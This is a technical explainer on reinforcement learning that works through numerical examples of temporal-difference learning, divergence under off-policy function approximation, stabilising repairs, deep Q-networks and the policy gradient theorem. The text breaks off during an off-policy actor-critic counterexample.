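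In the earlier example with Start and Goal, Goal gives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 1/2. If the estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, the target on the first step in Goal is 1, so the estimate for Goal rises to 0.1. On the next step the target is 1 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 1.05, and the estimate rises to 0.195. The estimate for Goal gradually approaches the true value of 2. Each move from Start to Goal shifts the estimate for Start towards half the current estimate for Goal.

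A program can avoid bootstrapping by using the Monte Carlo method, which waits until the end of each run and uses the rewards that actually followed. But a program that bootstraps often learns faster, and can also learn from tasks that never end.

The update above evaluates whatever policy the program is following. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates the value of the best policy instead. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state:

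new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (highest *Q* in *s′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Suppose the estimates in Start are 0.86 for action A and 0.82 for action B. The program takes B, receives no reward and stays in Start. Q-learning uses the higher estimate, so the target is 1/2 × 0.86 = 0.43 even if the program takes B again next. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it uses data from one policy to learn about another. In on-policy learning, the two policies are the same.

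### Proofs for tables, and TD-Gammon

Watkins and Peter Dayan published a convergence proof for Q-learning in 1992, and by 1994 other researchers had proved similar results for TD learning. The proofs assume that the program stores its estimates in a table and keeps returning to every state. They also assume that the step sizes shrink slowly enough that the estimates can still move any distance, but fast enough that random errors average out. For Q-learning, any policy can produce the data as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

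Tabular temporal-difference learning converges for the same reason as value iteration. On average, each update moves one entry part of the way towards its Bellman replacement, which shrinks the largest error in the table. The update changes no other entry, so correcting one state's estimate cannot make another's less accurate.

Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM described TD-Gammon, a program that estimated the value of a position with a neural network, trained by TD learning on games against itself. Later versions played nearly as well as the best human players. Replacing the table with a formula whose parameters are shared across positions, as TD-Gammon did, is called function approximation.

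TD-Gammon encouraged people to expect that the convergence results for tables would carry over to function approximation, though this was unproved and there were already reasons for caution. Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called the backgammon result spectacular but pointed out that nobody had achieved anything similar in other games. Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, later proved a guarantee for TD-Gammon's own learning rule that is weaker than convergence to a single point. With a linear formula, the parameters stay within a bounded region but may oscillate there forever.

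### Two states and one weight

A linear formula estimates a state's value by multiplying each of the numbers that describe the state, called features, by an adjustable weight and adding the results. The smallest interesting case has two states and one weight, *w*. The first state has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

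With a linear formula, the TD update changes each weight by α × TD error × the feature of the state that the process has just left. Suppose the first state always leads to the second. The target is then γ × 2*w*, the TD error is (2γ − 1)*w*, and the update multiplies *w* by

1 + α(2γ − 1).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 1.08. If *w* starts at 10, the two states' estimates are 10 and 20 and the target is 18, so the update raises *w* to 10.8. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, which moves the target to 19.44 and increases the TD error from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, *w* is about 2,200 times its original size. A smaller α only slows the growth, which occurs whenever γ is above 1/2.

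TD learning updates *w* as if the target were fixed, but here raising *w* by 1 raises the first estimate by 1 and its target by 1.8. Because the update ignores the effect on the target, it isn't true gradient descent on the squared error. A gradient step that included both effects would shrink *w*, and some later fixes start from this observation.

So far the second state has had no update of its own. Now suppose it repeats with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode, after which the value is 0. With the same α and γ, each repeat multiplies *w* by 0.96, because the estimate of 2*w* has a target of only 1.8*w*. The final step multiplies it by 0.6. An episode contains one move out of the first state, nine repeats on average and one final step. The expected factor per episode is 0.48, so *w* shrinks by about half on average. Even with no repeats, *w* shrinks, because the factor is 1.08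 × 0.6, or about 0.65.

The growth in the first version therefore depends on updating the first state without the second, which can easily happen in off-policy learning. Suppose the second state offers two actions, and the policy under evaluation always takes one while the program that collects the data always takes the other. The learner then has to discard the data from the second state because they are irrelevant to the policy under evaluation. It keeps raising the first state's estimate because it predicts a reward from the second state, and it never gets the data that would correct that prediction.

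Estimates can also diverge when the learner fits its targets fully in each round instead of taking small steps. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gave a counterexample of this kind, in which the learner computes exact targets for both states and then picks the weight that fits them best. With the numbers used here, the current estimates are *w* and 2*w*, and the targets are 1.8*w* and 1.62*w*. The largest error falls from 2*w* in the estimates to 1.8*w* in the targets, as the proof for tables requires. But no single weight can match both targets, because the second estimate is always twice the first. The least-squares weight is 1.008*w*, which raises the largest error to 2.016*w*, so the error grows by 0.8% each round.

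In this case, the approximation step undoes the progress made by the Bellman replacement. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved convergence for a class of methods that avoid this, such as *k*-nearest-neighbour, which estimates a state's value by averaging the stored values of similar states. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so it cannot enlarge the largest error. Linear formulas and neural networks can extrapolate, so they lack this protection.

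### Baird's counterexample

One could still suspect that the formula is too crude, since one weight has to serve two states. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave an example that rules this out as a general explanation. The version now in common use has seven states and eight weights:

- States 1 to 6 have the estimated values 2*w*₁ + *w*₈, 2*w*₂ + *w*₈ and so on up to 2*w*₆ + *w*₈.
- State 7 has the estimated value *w*₇ + 2*w*₈.
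- In every state, one action leads to state 7 and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6, each with equal probability.
- The policy under evaluation always chooses the move to state 7. The policy that collects the data does so with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often.
- All rewards are 0, and γ is 0.99.

The true value of every state is 0, which the formula gives when all the weights are 0. The formula has more weights than there are states, and it can also represent any other set of seven values. If the learner fitted its targets exactly in each round, the method would be equivalent to storing the values in a table and would converge.

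TD learning diverges nonetheless. Suppose *w*₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six estimates are then 3 each, and the seventh is 12. Under the evaluated policy, every state leads to state 7, so every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 for each of the first six states and −0.12 for the seventh.

All seven estimates share *w*₈. Updates from the first six states raise it strongly, while the update from the seventh lowers it very weakly. Since *w*₈ counts double in state 7, the target for the first six states rises faster than their estimates. With α = 0.01, one averaged update over all seven states raises the first six estimates to 3.13 and the seventh to 12.15, and the error of the first six grows from 8.88 to 8.90. After 1,000 such sweeps, the first six estimates are about 560 and the seventh is about 680. These sweeps involve no randomness, so the divergence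 cannot come from noisy data or from ignorance of the transition probabilities. As in the one-weight example, a smaller step size only delays the divergence.

On-policy learning, which updates states as often as the evaluated policy visits them, prevents divergence here. After its first move, that policy stays in state 7 forever. Each update there shrinks the estimate for state 7 by 0.05 per cent, so it converges to 0. The same updates also lower *w*₈, so from these starting weights the other six estimates end up at −1.8 if nothing else corrects them. On-policy learning therefore does not make the estimates accurate in states that the policy never visits.

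### Boyan and Moore's failures and Sutton's reply

Baird designed his example to fail, but Boyan and Moore found that failure was common on ordinary control tasks. They replaced the table in value iteration with a function fitted to a sample of states. In each round, their program used the current fit to compute a new target for every sampled state, then refitted the function to those targets.

The easiest task was to cross a square to its upper right-hand corner in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5. The lowest possible cost from a point (*x*, *y*) is 20 − 10*x* − 10*y*, which even a linear formula can represent exactly. A second version added two costly oval puddles. In a third task, a car had to reach the top of a hill and sometimes had to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain speed.

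| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | lucky | diverged | converged | lucky |
| Square with puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car on the hill | not reported | not reported | converged | diverged |

"Lucky" means that the program ended with an optimal policy even though its estimates were wrong along the way. The linear formula took more than 500 rounds to reach one.

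The quadratic formula contains the linear one as a special case and fitted the targets more closely in every round, yet it diverged. Value iteration works outwards from the goal, so after a few rounds the correct intermediate costs are low near the goal and flat elsewhere. A quadratic surface that is flat in the middle and bends down at the goal must also bend down at the opposite corner, so the estimated cost there came out too low. In the next round, points near that corner appeared to have a low-cost route away from the goal, which lowered their estimates further. Boyan and Moore called the resulting policy "anti-optimal" because it led away from the goal.

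In the puddle task, locally weighted regression, which fits a separate simple surface around each point, diverged even though it could represent the correct final costs almost perfectly. A method that can represent the right answer can still diverge if it cannot handle the intermediate steps.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, does not bootstrap. It starts with states at the goal and gradually adds others, each only after a simulated run from a neighbouring state has reached the goal at about the estimated cost. It fits its function only to these states. Grow-Support found near-optimal policies for every combination in the table. In the car task it left out 50 states near a sudden jump in the cost, so the user could at least see where the fit was unreliable. Boyan and Moore tested it on tasks without randomness, and noted that random ones would need several simulated runs per state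 and so more computation.

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a reply to Boyan and Moore, Sutton (1995) reported success on all of their control tasks and on a larger one, in which a two-link arm must swing itself upwards with a motor only at the middle joint. Sutton made two main changes. His programs learned from the states they encountered while acting, whereas Boyan and Moore's had swept through a fixed sample. He also used sparse coarse coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the state space. Each state belongs to one cell per grid, and its estimate is the sum of those cells' weights. An update affects only nearby states, so an error at one corner of the square cannot distort the estimates at the opposite corner.

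Sutton also tested relying on complete simulated or observed outcomes, as Grow-Support does, and found that it consistently performed much worse than bootstrapping. He concluded that reinforcement learning could work robustly with function approximation, but his experiments show only that it worked on these tasks with the kind of formula and the way of choosing states he used. Because he changed both at once, his results alone don't establish which change mattered.

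### The theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy

Sutton suspected that the choice of which states to update determined whether temporal-difference learning diverged. He pointed out to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that their 1996 counterexample would no longer work if the learner updated the states it actually visited. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), they credited this remark with starting their work and proved a theorem based on it.

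The theorem applies to a fixed policy and a linear formula. The policy must be able to lead from any state to any other, and in the long run it must spend a definite, positive share μ(*s*) of its time in each state *s*. The features must not duplicate one another, and the step sizes must shrink in the usual way. Under these conditions, the weights converge with probability 1 if the learner updates states in the order it visits them. If there are infinitely many states, the theorem also requires some technical conditions that always hold when there are finitely many.

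On average, a TD update changes the list of weights *w* by α(*b* − *Aw*). The vector *b* depends on the rewards, and the key matrix *A* is

*A* = *X*ᵀ*D*(*I* − γ*P*)*X*.

*X* has one row of features per state, *D* has the shares μ(*s*) on its diagonal, *P* contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and *I* is the identity matrix. The average updates converge if *A* is positive definite, meaning that *y*ᵀ*Ay* is positive for every nonzero list of weights *y*. In that case, −*Aw* always moves the weights toward zero. With a single weight, *A* is a number, and the condition is that it is positive.

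To see why it holds, let *v* = *Xy* be the values that the formula assigns to the states with weights *y*. Then *y*ᵀ*Ay* equals the average of *v*(*s*)² minus γ times the average of *v*(*s*) × *v*(next state), where both averages use the shares μ. The argument takes three steps:

1. The average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The subtracted term is therefore at most γ times the square root of (average of *v*(*s*)²) × (average of *v*(next state)²).
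2. The shares μ describe the long run, so they are the same one step later. If a learner picks states according to μ and follows the policy for one step, the next states are distributed according to μ too. The two average squares are therefore equal.
3. So *y*ᵀ*Ay* is at least (1 − γ) times the average of *v*(*s*)², which is positive.

The second step fails if the learner picks states in some other way. In Baird's example, the learner picks state 7 only a seventh of the time, but every target uses state 7's estimate. At the start, the average squared estimate is about 28 for the current states and 144 for the next ones.

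In the example with estimates *w* and 2*w*, where the second state repeats with probability 0.9, the number *A* depends on how the learner divides its updates between the two states. (The theorem is about processes that never end, but the same reasoning applies to episodes.)

| Share of updates at the first state | *A* | Average factor for *w* per update, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.80 | 1.080 |
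| Half | −0.02 | 1.002 |
| 1/11, as under the policy itself | 0.62 | 0.938 |

The switch from growth to decay comes at a share of about 49 per cent. Off-policy learning can therefore converge, and often does if the data are close to what the policy would produce, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a partial converse. For any fixed way of sampling states that ignores where the process goes, and any discount factor above 5/6, TD learning diverges on at least one process. Their construction again uses two states with features 1 and 2. The process can depend on the sampling method, so the result does not show that any single process causes divergence under every method.

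Earlier successes had mostly relied on states that the learner visited while following its policy, and the failures had not. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explained both groups of results by making that difference an explicit condition for convergence, a move Lakatos called lemma-incorporation.

Convergence does not guarantee good estimates. For the basic TD update, the theorem limits the final error to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, counting each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. With γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper bound that reduces the factor to about 7. The theorem also covers versions of TD learning that bootstrap less and rely more on observed rewards, and the bound improves as bootstrapping decreases. Experiments such as Sutton's had often favoured a good deal of bootstrapping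 because it learned faster, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open how best to balance speed against accuracy.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data a learner needs, either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) calculated this for a version that averages its weights over time, in *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation*. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general.

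### Divergence without off-policy data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that the linearity condition matters too. In their second counterexample, the algorithm updates states exactly as often as the policy visits them, but it estimates their values with a nonlinear formula. The process has three states arranged in a ring. At each step it stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the next state. Every reward is 0, so every state's true value is 0.

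The formula has a single parameter, and the three estimates it produces always add up to zero. Together they can therefore be plotted as one point in a plane, with the correct answer at the origin. As the parameter increases, the point spirals slowly outwards.

The Bellman replacement rotates the point by 60 degrees around the origin, which is the correct answer, and multiplies its distance from the origin by γ/2. The resulting target is less than half as far from the origin as the point is. TD learning cannot jump to the target, because changing the parameter only moves the point along the spiral. The direction along the spiral that initially brings the point closer to the target also takes it slightly further from the origin. As the point moves, the target stays 60 degrees ahead, so the point keeps moving outward along the spiral forever.

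With a linear formula, the estimates that the weights can produce form a flat surface through the origin. The point on that surface nearest to a target is never farther from the origin than the target is, provided that the distance weights each state by μ, the share of time the policy spends there. If the estimates form a curve instead, the nearest point can be farther from the origin than the target.

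Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average motion of the parameter and did not write out a full proof for the random updates. They described the formula as somewhat contrived and meant the example as a warning about nonlinear methods, rather than a reason to ban them. But the formula is smooth, so smoothness alone does not guarantee convergence. In 1997 they did not know whether a neural network, the kind of formula used in the famous TD-Gammon program, could diverge in the same way.

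### The deadly triad

Researchers now call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the "deadly triad". With linear formulas, TD learning can avoid divergence if any one of the three is absent. A table removes function approximation, and Monte Carlo targets remove bootstrapping. If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the 1997 theorem guarantees convergence. This rule does not extend to every nonlinear formula, since the spiral example diverges even with on-policy data.

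Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are all hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation, and bootstrapping saves data and computation. Off-policy learning lets a program learn about many policies from one stream of experience, and lets people evaluate a policy before they try it. Li and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where researchers want to reuse data from earlier treatments because collecting new data can be expensive and risky. A safety team that wants to assess a policy without running it must also use data from other policies, so it cannot rely on the on-policy theorem. According to Lim and Lee (2023), in *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning*, a gap between theory and practice remains even though deep neural networks have succeeded on many tasks that involve all three.

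The 1997 theorem also assumes that the policy stays fixed. Most programs use their value estimates to improve the policy as they learn, which changes the states they visit and hence the matrix *A*. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that the estimates converge if the policy eventually stops changing, but that in some examples it never does. Baird and Moore's *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998) lists known counterexamples for Q-learning and related methods, including some in which learning alternates between the best and worst possible policies. Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2012) gives cases in which the estimates diverge even though the program always follows the policy that currently looks best.

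## Repairs to value learning and errors in policy-gradient theory, 1995 to 2026

Between 1995 and 2016, researchers found several repairs and proved that, under stated conditions, they stop temporal-difference learning with linear formulas from diverging. Most large programs use none of these repairs and rely instead on neural networks with practical safeguards. Many also adjust the policy directly, using a theorem about policy gradients that researchers have misapplied more than once.

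### Residual gradients

Baird proposed the first repair, the residual-gradient method, in the same 1995 paper as the seven-state counterexample. It minimises the squared Bellman error, the squared difference between a state's estimated value and its expected target. Unlike TD learning, it follows the true gradient of this error, which accounts for how the target changes when the weights change.

In the earlier one-weight example, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the TD error is 0.8*w* and TD learning multiplies *w* by 1.08. The residual-gradient update also accounts for the error rising by 0.8 when *w* rises by 1. It subtracts 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8*w*, which multiplies *w* by 0.936, so the weight shrinks towards its correct value of 0. Because this is ordinary gradient descent, the usual convergence proofs apply. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), these proofs hold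 under mild conditions even for neural networks and off-policy data, though they show convergence only to a local minimum.

The residual-gradient method can be extremely slow. In Baird's example, state 7 leads back to itself, so its estimate and its target move almost together. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, calculated that with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.005, each update of state 7 multiplies its estimate by 0.99975. Halving the estimate takes about 2,800 updates. The shrinkage is proportional to (1 − γ)², so halving it with γ = 0.99 would take a hundred times as many. Baird proposed mixing the residual-gradient update with the ordinary one, hoping to keep the convergence of the first and most of the speed of the second.

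The method can also settle on the wrong values. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. B then gives an undiscounted reward of 1, and C gives 0. The correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but with these values every move out of A has a TD error of +1/2 or −1/2. A residual-gradient learner that minimizes the squared errors it observes settles on 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C instead. This splits each error of 1/2 into two errors of 1/4, which halves the total squared error per episode from 1/4 to 1/8.

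A simulator can avoid this by drawing two independent next states from A, so that the random part of the error averages out. A robot in the real world can't go back and draw a second one. Two draws don't always help, either. Suppose A is really two states to which the formula gives the same features, one always leading to B and the other always to C. Nothing is random after the start, so a second draw is identical to the first, and the values 3/4 and 1/4 minimise the exact Bellman error.

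### Gradient TD

In 2008 Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei introduced the next repair, gradient TD (GTD), in *A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning*. GTD still uses gradient descent, but it minimises the squared length of the average TD update. When that length is zero, TD learning leaves the weights unchanged on average.

With a single weight and no rewards, the average TD update multiplies *w* by 1 − α*A*, where *A* is the number from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem. This factor exceeds 1 when *A* is negative. GTD instead multiplies *w* by 1 − α*A*², and *A*² is positive whether *A* is positive or negative. If the learner updates only the first state of the earlier example, *A* is −0.8 and GTD multiplies *w* by 0.936. If the learner divides its updates equally between the two states, *A* is −0.02 and the factor is 0.99996, so *w* still shrinks but takes more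 than 17,000 updates to halve.

*A*² is a product of two averages, and using the same single sample for both gives a biased estimate of the product. GTD therefore estimates one factor with a second set of weights, which tracks the average update, and uses each new sample to estimate the other. Its memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of features. Least-squares methods were already stable off-policy, but they store a matrix that grows with the square of that number, reaching 10¹² entries for a million features.

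The convergence theorem holds for any pair of policies, as long as the data include the actions of the policy under evaluation. It assumes independent samples with bounded variance, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and an invertible matrix *A*. A second theorem extends it to data from a single long run. Sutton and colleagues noted that practitioners had often ignored the divergence problem. Nobody had reported outright divergence in an application, but the researchers suspected that the instability was causing less obvious problems.

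GTD learned slowly, and the 2009 paper offered two faster versions, GTD2 and TDC. Both minimise the projected Bellman error, which is the difference between the estimates and the closest values to the target that the formula can represent. Minimising this error gives the correct values for B and C even when A is two states that the formula cannot tell apart. TDC makes the same update as TD learning plus a correction that starts at zero. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, GTD2 still learned more slowly than TD learning. TDC roughly matched TD learning, including on a Go program with a million features, but needed about twice the computation.

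Zhu and Murray (2022), in *Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning*, wrote that slow convergence had kept all these stable off-policy methods out of common use. Yao tried TDC on Baird's example with many pairs of step sizes. With the best pair, the projected error came close to zero, but the error in the values was still above 2 after 10,000 steps.

Yao traced this to an assumption that Baird's example does not meet. The TDC proof requires *A* and a second matrix to be invertible, but neither can be, because the example has eight weights and only seven states. For decades researchers had tested their repairs on an example the theorems did not cover. Yao's own variant, which reuses stored samples and needs only one step size, brought the error in the values close to zero.

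*R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026) removed the assumption by adding a penalty that guarantees a unique solution but introduces some bias. With one weight and a feature whose average square is 1, the solution equals the usual one divided by 1 + 1/(*cA*²), where the designer chooses *c*. With *c* = 100, the solution is 99 per cent of the usual one if *A* is 1, but only half if *A* is 0.1. A larger *c* reduces the bias but also weakens the protection when *A* is close to zero.

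### Kolter's example

Gradient TD changes how the learner reaches the TD solution but does not improve the solution itself. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) showed that when learning is off-policy, this solution can be arbitrarily bad even if the formula can represent the true values almost perfectly.

The example has two states, and either is equally likely to come next from both. The discount factor is 0.99, and the rewards make the true values 1 and 1.05. The formula multiplies one weight *w* by a feature, which is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so *w* = 1 gives estimates within 0.001 of the true values. The policy spends half its time in each state. If the first state instead makes up a fraction *p* of the data, the TD solution is as follows.

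| Frequency of the first state, *p* | TD solution for *w* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (on-policy) | 0.998 |
| 0.70 | 1.31 |
| 0.71 | 3.68 |
| 0.711 | 10.5 |
| 0.72 | 0.54 |

The solution *w* is *b*/*A*, and *A* passes through zero at a frequency of about 0.7114. As the frequency crosses that point, *w* jumps from enormous and positive to enormous and negative. GTD would converge at every other frequency, as its theorem says, but near this one it would converge to a useless solution, and very slowly, because *A*² is tiny there. The on-policy theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proves convergence and also bounds the error of the solution, but the GTD theorem has no such bound.

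Kolter proposed reweighting the data until they meet a condition under which an error bound holds. In this example, the condition allows *p* up to about 0.51. The bound is the smallest achievable error times (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ), where κ measures how far the data are from the policy's own distribution. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 199 even when κ is 1, its lowest value.

### Emphatic TD

Another repair keeps the TD update but changes how much weight each state gets. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015; journal version 2016) starts from the idea that a learner should update a state in proportion to how much it uses that state's estimate as a target.

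Their method weights each update by a running number called the followon trace. It starts at 1, and after each step the learner multiplies it by γ and by the importance-sampling ratio, then adds 1. This ratio is the probability of the chosen action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that collects the data. On average, the trace measures how often the evaluated policy would visit each state if it took over from whatever state the data-collecting policy had reached.

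Sutton and colleagues use an example with two states, whose estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. From either state, moving left leads to the first state and moving right leads to the second. The evaluated policy always moves right, while the policy that generates the data moves left or right with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, *A* is −0.2 and TD learning diverges. Emphatic weighting gives the first state a weight of 0.5. The second state gets 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 9.5, because the evaluated policy would move there and stay. With these weights, *A* is 3.4.

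The theorem states that *A* is positive definite under this weighting if the features are linearly independent and the data cover all the actions the evaluated policy might take. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), by Huizhen Yu, then proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink appropriately. Emphatic TD needs only one set of weights and one step size.

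The drawback of emphatic TD is its high variance. In the example, the ratio is 2 when the coin flip selects right and 0 otherwise. If only the first state is given weight, so that nothing is added to the trace after the start, the trace after 20 moves to the right is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000. Twenty such moves in a row occur about once in a million tries, so the average trace is only 0.12, but the variance is about 15,500 and grows without limit as the number of steps increases. In 50 simulated runs of the two-state example, TD learning diverged every time. Most runs of emphatic TD quickly approached zero, while a few moved far from it before coming back.

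On harder problems the jumps can make learning diverge, as *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports for emphatic TD on Baird's example. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes linearly independent features and a step size that shrinks over time. Baird's example has eight features for seven states, so they cannot be linearly independent, and experiments usually keep the step size constant. Limiting the ratios inside the trace prevented divergence in those tests but slowed learning. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) replaced the trace with a learned estimate of its average, which greatly reduced the variance on a milder version of Baird's example.

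However, *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) points out that learning the trace with gradient TD brings back Kolter's problem, because the error of the estimate can be arbitrarily large unless the features represent the trace perfectly. The paper calls reducing the variance in a theoretically sound way an open problem.

### Deep Q-networks

While theorists worked on linear formulas, a team at DeepMind used neural networks. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network and old data, so it had all three parts of the deadly triad, and no theorem guaranteed that it would converge.

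DQN had two safeguards. The program stored its last million moves in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it, which kept it from training on many similar screens in a row. It also calculated its training targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that it refreshed only every 10,000 updates. In the game Breakout, the average score was 317 with both safeguards, 241 without the target network, 10 without the replay memory and 3 without either.

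A target network slows divergence but does not always prevent it. In the one-weight example, *w* moves towards 1.8 times a frozen copy of its old value. If the program waits long enough before refreshing the copy, *w* grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh. Without the copy, *w* would grow by 8 per cent at every update.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind tested how often the triad causes divergence in practice. They trained many variants of DQN on Atari games with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run diverged without bound, but in many the estimates temporarily rose above 100, which the researchers called soft divergence. Soft divergence was much rarer with a target network, and also rarer when the targets used several steps of observed rewards and so relied less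 on bootstrapping. The experiments covered only DQN variants on Atari games, so they do not show that neural networks are safe from divergence in general.

Divergence is a more serious problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed set of data and can't test its estimates by acting. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found the same mechanism as in the small examples, in which raising the network's estimate for an action in the data also raises its estimate for the action that supplies the target. They tracked a matrix analogous to −*A* and found that training diverged when its largest eigenvalue was positive. In one run, they fitted a line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at about step 605, and the network's numbers overflowed at that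 step.

The prediction rests on the assumption that the network's behaviour settles into a steady pattern. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their tests but could not explain it. Their remedy was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that changing one estimate has less effect on distant ones. It worked even when they kept only 1 per cent of the data, a condition under which earlier methods had failed.

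Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, explained this effect theoretically, proving that layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights can stabilise TD learning. They also built a version of Q-learning without a replay memory or target network, which trained up to 50 times faster than DQN by running many copies of a game in parallel. Elelimy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, applied gradient TD to neural networks and reported that their versions outperformed the widely used PPO algorithm on simulated robots.

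### The policy gradient theorem

A program can also adjust the policy directly. Suppose the policy chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a*|*s*), which depends on adjustable weights. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, gives the gradient of the expected return *J* from the starting state:

gradient of *J* = sum over *s* of *d*(*s*) × sum over *a* of [gradient of π(*a*|*s*)] × *Q*(*s*, *a*)

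Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking *a* in *s* and then following the policy, and *d*(*s*) is the expected number of visits to *s*, with a visit at step *t* weighted by γ^*t*. Changing the policy changes how often the agent visits each state, yet the formula contains no derivative of *d*.

The value of a state is the average of *Q* over the policy's actions. Its derivative has one part from the change in the action probabilities and another from the change in the values of later states. The second part is γ times the expected derivative of the next state's value, which splits in the same way. Repeating the split at every later state leaves only the action-probability terms, each discounted by γ once for every step taken to reach its state.

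In the Start and Goal example, suppose the policy plays action A in Start with probability *x*, with *p* = 3/4 and γ = 1/2 as before. The value of Start is then (4 + 2*x*)/(5 + 2*x*), and its derivative at *x* = 1/2 is 1/18, or about 0.056. The theorem gives the same result. At *x* = 1/2, *Q* is about 0.854 for A and 0.8125 for B, a difference of 1/24. The policy stays in Start with probability 1/2 at each step, so with discounting *d*(Start) is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Multiplying 1/24 by 4/3 gives 1/18.

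In practice the program does not know *Q*. An actor-critic method learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) at the same time. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a version that uses deep networks for both and aims to maximize the average reward per step. They proved that its error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates.

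The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. The critic needs a wide network, and the algorithm must keep its weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. The training data must come from the policy being trained, and under every policy the distribution of states must quickly stop depending on the starting state. The theorem guarantees a policy that small changes can improve only a little, within the critic's limits, but not necessarily the best policy. When Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm, a linear critic failed even on a simple pendulum. The linear case, where the theory is strongest, can therefore be of little practical use.

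### The off-policy actor-critic error

In 2012 Thomas Degris, Martha White and Richard Sutton published *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, which introduced a method for improving one policy using data from another. The method's objective is the average value of the policy being improved, weighted by how often the data-collecting policy visits each state. The exact gradient includes the effect on later states, which is hard to estimate off-policy, so they left that part out. They stated a theorem that a small enough step in the remaining direction never lowers the objective, whatever the form of the policy.

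Ehsan Imani, Eric Graves and Martha White gave a counterexample in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018). It has three states and two actions, and each episode lasts two steps:

- In the first state, action 0 leads to the second state and action 1 to the third.
- In the second state, action 0 pays 2 and action 1 pays nothing.
- In the third state, action 0 pays nothing and action 1 pays 1.

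The data-collecting policy takes action 0 a quarter of the time. It therefore spends 1/2 of its steps in the first state, 1/8 in the second and 3/8 in the third. The policy being improved has one weight for the first state and another that the second and third states share. It takes action 0 with probability *x* in the first state and with probability *y* in the other two.

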